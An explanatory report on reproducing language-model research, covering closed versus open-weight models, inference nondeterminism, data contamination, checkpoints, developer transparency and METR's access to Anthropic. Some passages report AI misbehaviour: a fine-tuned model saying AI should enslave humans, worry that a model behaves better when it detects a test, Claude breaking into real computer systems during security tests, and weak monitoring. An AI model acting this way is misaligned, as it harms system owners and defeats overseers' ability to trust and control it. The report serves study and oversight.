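A researcher who cannot see a closed model's probabilities could instead ask it which ending of a sentence makes more sense. This tests a different skill, answering questions about sentences, and earlier studies found that such tests favour larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. Closed models are often in this group, so the test may overstate their ability. Asking a model how confident it is has a similar weakness. A model cannot read its own probabilities, so when it suggests a diagnosis and writes "90% certain", the number may not match them.

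Some APIs report the probabilities of the tokens the model chose. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both from the early 2020s, that gives probabilities for words chosen by the researcher. They also know of no closed model that reveals its internal calculations. A researcher who has a model's weights can obtain both. Answering questions about how training shaped the model may also require its training data or checkpoints.

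### Which research goals each kind of model can serve

Michaelov and colleagues combine the three problems into six conclusions:

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that something is possible | Yes | Yes |
| Generate candidate solutions that others can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate a model | Only in principle, if the version problem is mitigated | Yes |
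| Compare models | Only in principle, if the version and credit problems are mitigated | Yes |
| Explain a model from its behaviour | Only in principle, if all three problems are mitigated | Yes |
| Explain a model from its internal workings | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

The goals in the first two rows do not require repeating the experiment. If a system has done something once, it is possible, and a mathematician can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. "Only in principle" means that closed models would be enough if developers gave guarantees and information they do not currently give.

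The table is more lenient about evaluation than the paper's text, which lists the credit problem as a threat to evaluation too. The two are consistent if "evaluate a model" means testing the whole product. A paper that reports how "Claude" scored on a test should therefore specify whether the score is for the model or the service.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

The "yes" entries for open-weight models assume that researchers control how the model runs. The weights alone do not guarantee identical answers, because computers round numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example in which the order of addition changes the sum:

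(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

In the first case, 0.1 is so small next to the large number that it is lost in rounding. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers, so an answer can depend on how busy the server is. The differences are tiny and usually harmless. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one is chosen, and all the text that follows may then be different.

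The Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen3 model 1,000 times with the temperature set to 0, which makes the model always choose the most likely token. This should produce the same text every time, but the Lab got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the Lab rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical. With this change, a test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of about 34% for a similar feature in SGLang, a free program for running models.

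Hardware and number format can also change the results. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small open-weight models at temperature 0 under 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. In BF16, a common 16-bit format that keeps few digits, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9.15 points on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest and 1.04 points on MATH500, a set of 500 problems. In a 32-bit format, the figures were 0 and 0.12. The contest has only 30 questions, so each is worth more than 3 points. Reasoning models are especially sensitive because they write long texts with many near-ties between possible next words. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one set-up, but under another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

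Ranking tasks can be even less stable. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) had a hosted model rank ten candidates in each of 100 requests, then sent identical requests the next day. The complete ranking was the same 78 times, and the top candidate was the same 95 times. Repeats on the same day agreed no better, which is evidence against their first suspicion that the provider had changed something overnight. Four providers had similar problems, with typical agreement between 74% and 88%. Many of the candidates were almost tied, which made this an unusually hard test.

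Zhu and Zhang also ran a model on their own server, using software designed to keep batch size from affecting the output. The software helped while the server was quiet, but disagreement rose 8.4-fold when the server was handling other requests at the same time. This conflicts with the perfect result at Thinking Machines Lab. A researcher who needs identical outputs should test the set-up under realistic load.

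Few researchers have the hardware for the largest open-weight models, so many rent access from a hosting company, which brings back some of the problems of closed models. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services that offer gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The six that used a faster version with 8-bit numbers scored 5.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 9 points lower on the 2025 AIME contest than the 13 that used 16-bit numbers. The paper gives the largest AIME gap as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another, so its figures are best treated as rough. Hosts also choose different settings. Parikh tested 15 services that offer DeepSeek V4 Flash. On 11 of them the model reasoned before nearly every answer, on three it never did, and on one it did so 38% of the time.

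These measurements suggest that Michaelov and colleagues are too optimistic when they write that renting an open-weight model from a host resolves the versioning problem. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) shows how the problem can return. Hung chose four open-weight models so that others could replicate the study, then ran them through hosted services. One was an 8-bit version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and some of its questions went to a second service whose name contains "2507". Hung describes the two as having the same weights, but the number marks an update from July 2025, three months after the original. Another model had the address "mistral-large-latest", which Mistral can redirect to a different model at any time. Hung recorded all these details, so readers can at least see what happened and download the right files.

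### A worked example: from 84% to 78%

Suppose a researcher gives a model 500 questions and it answers 420 correctly, or 84%. A year later, a colleague repeats the test and counts 390 correct answers, or 78%. Has the model become worse?

The colleague should first ask whether chance could explain the drop. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

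√(0.84 × 0.16 / 500 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 500) ≈ 0.025,

or about 2.5 points. The drop of 6 points is 2.4 times as large. If nothing had changed, a gap of this size in either direction would occur only about 1.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 11 points, so something probably changed, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

If both researchers used the same questions and kept every answer, they can estimate the difference more precisely by counting the answers that changed. Suppose 40 of 500 answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. The standard error of this 6-point drop is √(50 − 30²/500) / 500, or about 1.4 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

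The remaining explanations depend on what the colleague can check:

| Possible explanation | Can a user of the closed model rule it out? | Can someone with the stored weights rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | In part: by repeating today's test, but not last year's | Yes, by repeating both |
| The colleague used different prompts or scoring | Yes, if the first researcher saved them | Yes, if the first researcher saved them |
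| The developer changed the weights | No: a dated name helps, but users cannot verify it | Yes, by comparing the file with the original |
| Hidden instructions, filters or routing changed | No | Yes: the colleague controls all the software |
| Settings such as reasoning effort changed | Only the settings that the API shows | Yes, if the first researcher recorded them |
| Hardware, number format or batch size changed | No | Yes, if the first researcher recorded them |

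Differences in hardware and batch size are too small a source of variation to explain a drop of 6 points. Yuan and colleagues found that they produced a standard deviation of about 1 point on 500 questions, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 points for the difference between two runs. A switch to 8-bit numbers could explain nearly all of the drop, judging by the 5.5 points that Gao and colleagues measured on a test of the same length.

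With the stored weights, the colleague can restore the original set-up and see whether the score returns to 84%. If it does, changing one thing at a time will reveal the cause. With the closed model, the colleague can report only that the service scored 84% on one date and 78% on another. If the developer has retired the model, the colleague cannot make even the second measurement.

### When researchers need a closed model

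Closed models came first in all three of the late-2026 rankings described earlier, and researchers may learn little about what AI can do by studying a weaker model. But Michaelov and colleagues argue that reported performance alone is generally not a good enough reason to choose a closed model, until somebody shows that version changes and hidden software do not explain the lead. In their view, a ranking is itself a comparison of models and has the same problems as other comparisons.

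This answer is convincing when the closed model's lead is small. It is weaker when a closed system does something that no open-weight model can do, because a hidden prompt is unlikely to explain that. But the researcher is then showing that something is possible, and the framework already accepts closed models for that purpose. Michaelov and colleagues also accept them as an upper benchmark for open models, and for research on how people use and respond to popular products and what harm those products may do. The best open-weight models, which trailed closed ones by about three months on one index, will usually be good enough for research on how language models work.

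Another objection is that running an open-weight model can require expertise and expensive computers, while using a chat service requires neither. The paper points to free software that makes open-weight models easier to run, and to the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart, which give researchers free access to the internal calculations of widely used open-weight models.

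### What a paper should record

Michaelov and colleagues propose a checklist that starts by asking whether any main claim depends on a model behaving the same way again. If so, the paper should show that readers can obtain an identical system and that the available information is sufficient for the claim. They want reviewers to treat the unjustified use of a closed model as valid grounds for rejection. Baltes and colleagues recommend testing an open model alongside any closed one, so that at least part of the study remains repeatable. Together with the evidence above, the two papers suggest recording:

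- **The exact model and dates.** Names such as "latest" need the version behind them. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) states that "deepseek-chat" meant DeepSeek-V4-Flash throughout its data collection in July 2026.
- **The route to the model.** This means the chat website, API or hosting company, or the source and download date of the weights.
- **Every prompt in full**, including the system prompt. Baltes and colleagues cite a finding that formatting alone can shift accuracy by up to 76 points.
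- **The settings**, such as temperature, reasoning effort and the number of runs.
- **The hardware, software version, number format and batch size**, if the researchers ran the model themselves.
- **Every answer, with the scoring code.** *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) released the raw output of 170,890 calls and lists a version and date for each hosted model.
- **The variation between identical runs.** Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs at a temperature above 0, with the average and error bars, or 32-bit numbers for a single run at temperature 0.

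This variation is best measured before the main study. Zhu and Zhang required 99% agreement between repeated rankings before they would move on to their research question, and they had to stop after almost 53,000 requests. They estimate that a pilot with about 2% as many requests would have shown that the requirement could not be met.

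## What outsiders can inspect with weights, data and checkpoints

Repeating a test can show that a result is stable, but researchers need more than prompts and answers to find out why a model behaves as it does. With the weights, they can examine and alter the calculations inside the model. With the training data, they can see what it learned from, and with checkpoints, they can see when a behaviour appeared. If they also have the training code, they can train a second model that differs from the first in a single respect.

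### Weights: finding where a behaviour sits

For *Emergent Misalignment*, published in early 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions. The team used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, so they didn't need the model's weights to discover the effect.

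Explaining the effect did require weights. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They fine-tuned it on bad medical advice until it too misbehaved on unrelated questions. Each layer of a model's calculation produces a long list of numbers, its internal state *h*. The team averaged these states over misaligned answers and over normal ones, and took the difference:

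*d* = mean(*h* | misaligned) − mean(*h* | normal).

If *d* represents the misbehaviour, then removing the part of each state that points along *d* should stop it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d* / |*d*|²) *d*.

This largely worked. The same *d* also worked on models that the team had fine-tuned on different data, so the different kinds of bad training had apparently caused a similar internal change. In one version, the team confined the change to nine very small additions to the weights. Six of them contributed to misbehaviour in general, and two contributed only to bad medical answers.

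Customers of closed services can't read *h* or subtract anything from it. But even this study can't explain why Alibaba's original training left the model so easy to corrupt. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that weights contain no links back to the text they came from. Researchers can study where a model stores a piece of knowledge and which documents supplied it only if the developer releases both the weights and the data.

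### Training data: leaked questions and sources

A high test score means little if the model saw the questions during training, a problem called contamination. Outsiders who have only the weights must infer contamination from the model's behaviour, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues did in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). They gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, and let it continue. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, but for none in a set that appeared after the model's release.

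The result helped explain why other researchers had found that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when reinforcement learning rewarded random answers. When Wu and colleagues used freshly generated problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Their evidence that the model had memorized the test is strong, but it can't show which documents contained the problems or how often the model was trained on them.

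Someone with the training data can search it. For *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues built search tools for ten large public datasets. They found that the training text contained questions from several well-known language tests, including the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a model must work out what a pronoun refers to. They also found that about half of the documents in one dataset, RedPajama, were duplicates.

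Outsiders who find a test question in the training data still can't tell from that alone how much it raised the model's score. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues measured this effect in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* They trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters on data with test questions inserted up to 144 times. With about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, even a little contamination inflated the scores. With more than five times as much data, the effect of even 144 repetitions could disappear.

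Developers now usually train for much longer than that. AMD, a chipmaker, trained its three-billion-parameter model Instella on 4.07 trillion tokens in the first stage alone (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Instella*). That is almost 1,400 tokens per parameter, or nearly 70 times the rule of thumb. A leaked test question may have had little effect on the final score if it appeared early in such a run, but it is more worrying if it appeared near the end. An auditor therefore needs to know the order of the data as well as its contents.

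With the training data, outsiders can also trace an answer to possible sources. OLMoTrace, a tool that Ai2 introduced in a 2025 paper of the same name, searches 4.6 trillion tokens of training data within a few seconds for passages that match an OLMo model's answer word for word. It keeps the long and unusual matches and displays the documents that contain them. A match proves that the text was in the data, but not that the document caused the answer, and the tool misses sources that the model paraphrased.

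AMD disclosed that it made 28.5 million tokens of the mathematics data for Instella, its fully open model, from the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. It had another model turn each question into a small program, then changed the numbers to produce new questions and answers. Readers can therefore judge Instella's improvement on the GSM8K test knowing that it was trained on variations of questions from the same collection. But the model that wrote the programs was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, whose own training data Alibaba has not published, so even a fully open model can contain material that nobody outside Alibaba can trace. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that training on the output of such models adds a second layer of unknown sources.

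### Checkpoints: dating a behaviour

Checkpoints let outsiders study how a model changes during training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues took checkpoints that Ai2 had saved while training OLMo-1B, fine-tuned each one into an assistant, and compared the results. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Most developers would expect more training to produce a better assistant.

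The difference is small and could be a fluke of one model's training, so the team also ran controlled experiments. They concluded that long training makes the weights more sensitive to any later change, so fine-tuning does more damage. If only the final OLMo-1B had been released, nobody would have known that an earlier copy was better for fine-tuning.

The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can date a behaviour. *SwaFlow* (2026), a Japanese study of an experimental type of language model, comes with 386 checkpoints, mostly 40 billion tokens apart. If an ability is missing from one checkpoint and present in the next, it appeared during the training between them. The release also includes the order of the data and code to regenerate the text behind any training step, so researchers can read what the model was learning from in that interval. Anyone can also resume training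 from a checkpoint. A researcher who suspects that a particular batch of documents produced the ability could restart from the checkpoint before that batch and leave it out.

Developers save checkpoints in post-training too. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on AMD's newer model, lists checkpoints from six stages, from the first round of training to reinforcement learning. These checkpoints can help researchers work out whether a habit such as flattering the user came from web text, sample conversations or rewards.

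### Training code: changing one thing

Comparing two developers' models rarely reveals the cause of a difference, because the models differ in hundreds of ways. Researchers with the code and data can isolate a cause by training two models that are identical except for one change. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) to test whether removing the relevant documents before training keeps a model from gaining dangerous biological knowledge.

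The researchers first flagged documents that contained terms from a list, then used a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text, to select which of these to remove. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of dangerous biology, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. However, these models could still use such information if it was in the prompt.

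The unfiltered models make this result convincing. Without them, a critic could attribute the missing knowledge to the models' small size or to some quirk of the training.

The main limitation of such experiments is scale. The models in *Deep Ignorance* read about 550 billion tokens each, so training one took roughly

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations,

less than a four-hundredth of the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Nobody outside a few companies could afford the same comparison with models the size of Kimi K3, and an effect in a small model may be weaker or stronger in a large one. At the small end, however, retraining has become cheap. *Puro-2B* (2026) presents a model that a poorly funded laboratory could train on consumer graphics cards for less than $5,090, as a counterpart to Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B.

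When retraining takes little compute, it also helps outsiders inspect models whose developer has published the recipe but not the weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) provides weights for 16 of its models, the only ones cleared for release. For another 48 training runs, it provides the recipes and test outputs, so inspecting those models' internals requires training them again.

### Who makes fully open models, and how good they are

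Fully open models are more common than a list of popular products suggests. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) compares what developers disclose about the first round of training, and covers 27 releases with open weights and 14 that outsiders could substantially reproduce. Most fully open models come from universities, non-profits and companies that sell other products.

| Example | Parameters | Developer | Main support |
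|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 32 billion | Ai2 | Philanthropy, the US National Science Foundation, NVIDIA |
| Apertus (2025) | 70 billion | Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre | Swiss public funds |
| Marin 32B (2025) | 32 billion | An open project led from Stanford University | Computing time from Google |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | 3 billion | Hugging Face, which hosts models for download | The company |
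| Instella-MoE (2026) | 16 billion, of which 2.8 billion are active | AMD | The company |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (2025), partly open | About 30 billion | NVIDIA | The company |

The largest publicly announced grant is for Ai2. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation promised it $75 million and NVIDIA $77 million for open models for science. NVIDIA and AMD sell chips for training models, so they gain when more people can train one. AMD trained both generations of Instella entirely on its own chips, and the newer model's report presents the release as a way to develop models "on AMD platforms". Selling chips is a sensible commercial reason to publish everything, but that reason could disappear if the company's strategy changes. A government can also decline to renew public funding.

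These projects depend on one another. For the first Instella, AMD adapted Ai2's training code, used Ai2's tokenizer and took most of the first-stage data from a collection that Ai2 assembled. *SwaFlow* uses another Ai2 collection, Dolma 3 Mix, whose licence lets anyone redistribute it. If Ai2 stopped publishing, other groups would lose a source of data and code as well as the Olmo models.

A "fully open" model can still have conditions on its download. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, with all the training datasets available to download, but users must agree to an acceptable-use policy before they can get the two final models. The developers record who has agreed, which also lets them send out updates.

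At equal size, the best fully open models are now close to open-weight ones. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that earlier fully open models with three billion parameters lagged "by a considerable margin" on difficult tests. When Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, it compared the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version with Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Olmo scored 96.1% against Qwen's 95.4% on a mathematics test, but 58.1% against 67.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. AMD's newer Instella averages 73.2 on AMD's tests after post-training, and the company says this equals or beats open-weight models with a similar number of active parameters. Both developers chose the tests and the competitors, and at least the Qwen model was already seven months old when Ai2 made its comparison.

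The gap to the *best* open-weight models is much larger. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters as the largest Apertus model of 2025 and almost 90 times as many as Olmo 3. This gap is therefore probably due more to money than to openness itself, although developers who publish their data can't use some text that a secretive developer could.

### Landay's case that weights are not enough

In the summer of 2026, more than 20 companies, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter warning the US government against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. James Landay, a director of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), agreed with the letter's aim but thought the companies were defending the wrong thing. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he calls published weights without data "open distribution" rather than an open model,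 because outsiders still can't find out how the developer built the model or why it behaves as it does.

Landay says that without the training data, nobody can study how it shapes a model's cultural assumptions or check how fairly it represents different groups of people. Outsiders also cannot test new architectures at the scale where new behaviour appears, he says. He therefore wants releases to meet the top class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, though he would accept a thorough, auditable account of the data where the data itself is unavailable. He wants universities to build such models because they can plan beyond the next product and work on questions that will never earn money.

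Soligo and colleagues looked inside a model whose training data is secret, and tested their explanation by removing the direction they had found. So he overstates the problem when he says that researchers without the data can only observe a finished system from outside and guess. But he is right about causes that lie in training. *Deep Ignorance* and the OLMo-1B experiments would have been impossible with final weights alone.

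Landay also argues that major advances such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, came from published research that others could examine and build on. This is a good reason to publish methods but a weaker one to publish training data, because Google's work on the transformer had its impact chiefly through a paper and code. The hardest part of his proposal is the cost, because he wants universities to build the leading-edge systems they study, and the academic models in the table are far from the leading edge. Universities could answer many of his questions with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not the one about behaviour that appears only at large scale.

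### What developers disclose

Most people who study the strongest models have to rely on what the developer chooses to publish. The usual document is a system card, a report released with a model that describes its abilities, the tests it went through and the risks the developer found. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere compare what companies disclose. They check 100 indicators on topics such as training data, computing power, risks and use, and award a point for each one a company satisfies.

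In the latest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from December 2025, 13 companies averaged 40 points, down from 58 in 2024, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). The fall exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added at least four new companies, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains. IBM scored 95. xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each, and Stanford HAI found that they disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce them. The range is so wide that a company's own priorities evidently matter more than industry-wide pressure.

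The scores also depend on who prepared each report. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, and six whose reports the researchers compiled, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. A company that prepares its own report can add facts it has not published elsewhere. The models in the 2025 edition, such as Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, are also several generations old now.

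A company earns a point in the Index for disclosing something, whether or not anyone has checked that it is true. Closed developers offer a few kinds of access that allow some checking. OpenAI and Anthropic have given academics free API credits, which let them run more prompts but not inspect the model's internals. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test some models and sometimes publish the problems they find. The most detailed public record of privileged access comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

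### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's access and its freedom to publish varied from one project to the next, even within a few months.

| METR's work in 2026 | What Anthropic provided | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September | 10 business days of API access with visible reasoning, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one interview | Could review and edit |
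| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, October | The internal version of the report | Could redact or veto; made no redactions |
| Assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, November | Internal training metrics, scores of unreleased models, time with researchers | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |

Short tests before a release cover narrow questions. METR (2026) described its tests of Mythos 5.1 as a preliminary assessment of only the model's ability to do AI research. Three weeks later, METR (2026) published a similar summary for Claude Opus 5.5 and said it had not tried to verify compliance with Anthropic's safety thresholds or to judge whether the model was aligned. A reader who sees "independently evaluated by METR" in a system card could easily assume that METR had done both.

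Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

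Access to the internal report affected one of the reviewers' conclusions. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led them to believe that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers know that the examples exist and that they count against the monitoring, but they can't read them, so they can't judge whether the reviewers gave them too much or too little weight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report and did not examine the models or the monitoring system themselves.

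Earlier in the year, METR had also accepted one of Anthropic's conclusions while doubting the argument for it. In March, after seeing an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by the model was very low. But the reviewers worried that the model might behave better when it recognized a test. They also said they would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence that reviewers would not have for a model used only by the company's employees.

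METR got much more information for the November assessment, but the public got a smaller share of it. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher factor as plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Most of METR's team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

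METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. In METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders who doubt these conclusions cannot redo the analysis.

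Preparing material for outside reviewers can itself uncover problems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests that should have had no internet connection. The company had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

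Since October 2026, six METR staff have been able to use Anthropic's internal tools almost as freely as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Such access covers things outsiders cannot learn from published weights, such as how a company monitors its internal agents and what its unreleased models are like.

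But the evaluators still ask everyone else to trust their judgement. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, thinks this is premature. An auditor can check a company's accounts in private because accountants agree on what the figures mean. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. While the methods are in dispute, other scientists need to see the evidence to improve them. Anthropic worries that publishing would help its competitors. That is a real drawback, and it may justify withholding details of how the company trains its models. It is harder to see why it would justify withholding examples of failed monitoring, unless those examples would also show someone how to evade the monitoring.

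## Finding out which model produced a dataset or text, and whether it was released

People need to know which model they are studying to repeat a test on it or inspect its weights. Someone who finds a dataset or a passage of text often does not know which model produced it. The source may name a product that has run on several models, give a model name that the developer has since reused, or not name a model or product.

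### Looking up a model

Four steps are usually enough to establish a model's status:

1. Find the exact name and version. Papers tend to give it in the methods section or an appendix, and datasets on their card, the page that describes them on a site such as Hugging Face. Code and file names can be more precise than the prose. Copy the name in full, including any date, as in "gpt-4o-2024-08-06".
2. Look for the weights on the developer's own pages, and note the licence and the upload date. The name has to match exactly: GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, for instance, have different licences.
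3. If the developer has not published the weights, check whether a service still offers the model.
4. Write down the status on the day the data appeared and the status today, with both dates. The possible entries are unreleased, closed, retired (a closed model that the developer has withdrawn), open-weight and fully open.

Developers' notices are the best evidence for the third step. OpenAI keeps a list that marks each model as active, deprecated (still usable, but with a shutdown date) or shut down. On that list, GPT-5 and o3 are due to shut down on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most models, but it may withdraw a preview with about two weeks' notice. After a shutdown, some customers may still be able to use a model by arranging dedicated capacity.

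Many sources name only a product, such as ChatGPT, which has run on many models and whose hidden instructions may also have changed. The right entry is "closed model, version unknown", with the dates the researchers used the product. Those dates narrow the list of candidate models. To narrow it further, a reader has to ask the researchers, who may still have their logs.

If a source mentions "an internal model", that means only that the public could not use the model at the time. It could be an early version of a later product, an abandoned experiment, or somebody else's open-weight model with private fine-tuning. A later product with similar abilities doesn't prove that the two are the same model. Only the developer can confirm that, and even then the weights may differ, as they did between the two releases of Muse Spark 1.2. Readers of AI-written proofs often face this problem, but they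 can still check the proof.

### Five datasets

| Dataset | What produced the text | Status when the data appeared | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 output dataset (OpenAI, May 2019) | Four sizes of GPT-2 | Two smaller sizes open-weight, two larger ones unreleased | Open-weight |
| Preference data (Anthropic, April 2022) | A series of in-house models | Unreleased | Unreleased, as far as the public record shows |
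| Alpaca (Stanford, March 2023) | OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | Closed | Retired |
| Samples behind the smaller R1 models (DeepSeek, January 2025) | At least in part, an unfinished version of R1 | Unreleased, although the finished R1 was open-weight | The same |
| Financial-risk texts (Ericsson, 2026) | Seven named models | At least six open-weight | The same |

OpenAI published 500,000 samples from each of the four sizes of GPT-2. It generated half of them by sampling from all possible tokens and half by sampling from only the 40 most likely. A timeline that OpenAI posted in August 2019 dates the dataset to May, when the company was still withholding the two largest models over concerns about misuse. It released the largest in November, so for six months researchers could study that model's output but could not run it. Matching the samples to the model takes some care, because the dataset's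 files label it "1542M" while the August post gives it 1,558 million parameters.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the research behind Anthropic's data. The researchers updated their models about once a week with new human feedback, so the responses did not all come from one model. *Constitutional AI* (2022) explains that each item consists of a prompt and two model-written responses, and that a crowdworker marked the more helpful or more harmless one. A model trained on the data learns from both the models' writing and the workers' judgement. Anthropic did not launch its first public model, Claude, until 2023.

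The model that produced the Alpaca dataset is easy to identify as OpenAI's text-davinci-003. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, had the model generate 52,000 more for less than $500, and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on the result. OpenAI warned in *PSA*, a notice on its forum, that customers would lose access to text-davinci-003 after 4 January 2024.

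*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs how DeepSeek made R1. Partway through, DeepSeek trained the model on about 800,000 samples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning samples, then used the same set to train smaller Qwen and Llama models. The finished R1 cannot have written these samples, because they were used to train it. The smaller models' download pages call them "DeepSeek-R1-curated", according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), but that label doesn't specify what wrote each one. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and the smaller models but does not appear to have published the samples. People can generate similar text with R1, but they can't check which mistakes the smaller models learned from.

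*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) used 16,384 texts from each of seven models, 114,688 in all. The models include gpt-oss-120b and deepseek-v3.2, which anyone can download. But the label "qwen2.5-32b" could mean either of two models that Alibaba published, one that only continues text and one that follows instructions.

### Mistakes, habits and terms that come with the data

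A model that trains on another model's output can pick up its faults. Alpaca wrote shorter answers than ChatGPT, which Taori and colleagues trace to text-davinci-003. It also gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974. That mistake may have come from text-davinci-003 or from LLaMA, Alpaca's base model. Anyone can search Alpaca's 52,000 training examples for the mistake, but OpenAI's customers can no longer test text-davinci-003 for it.

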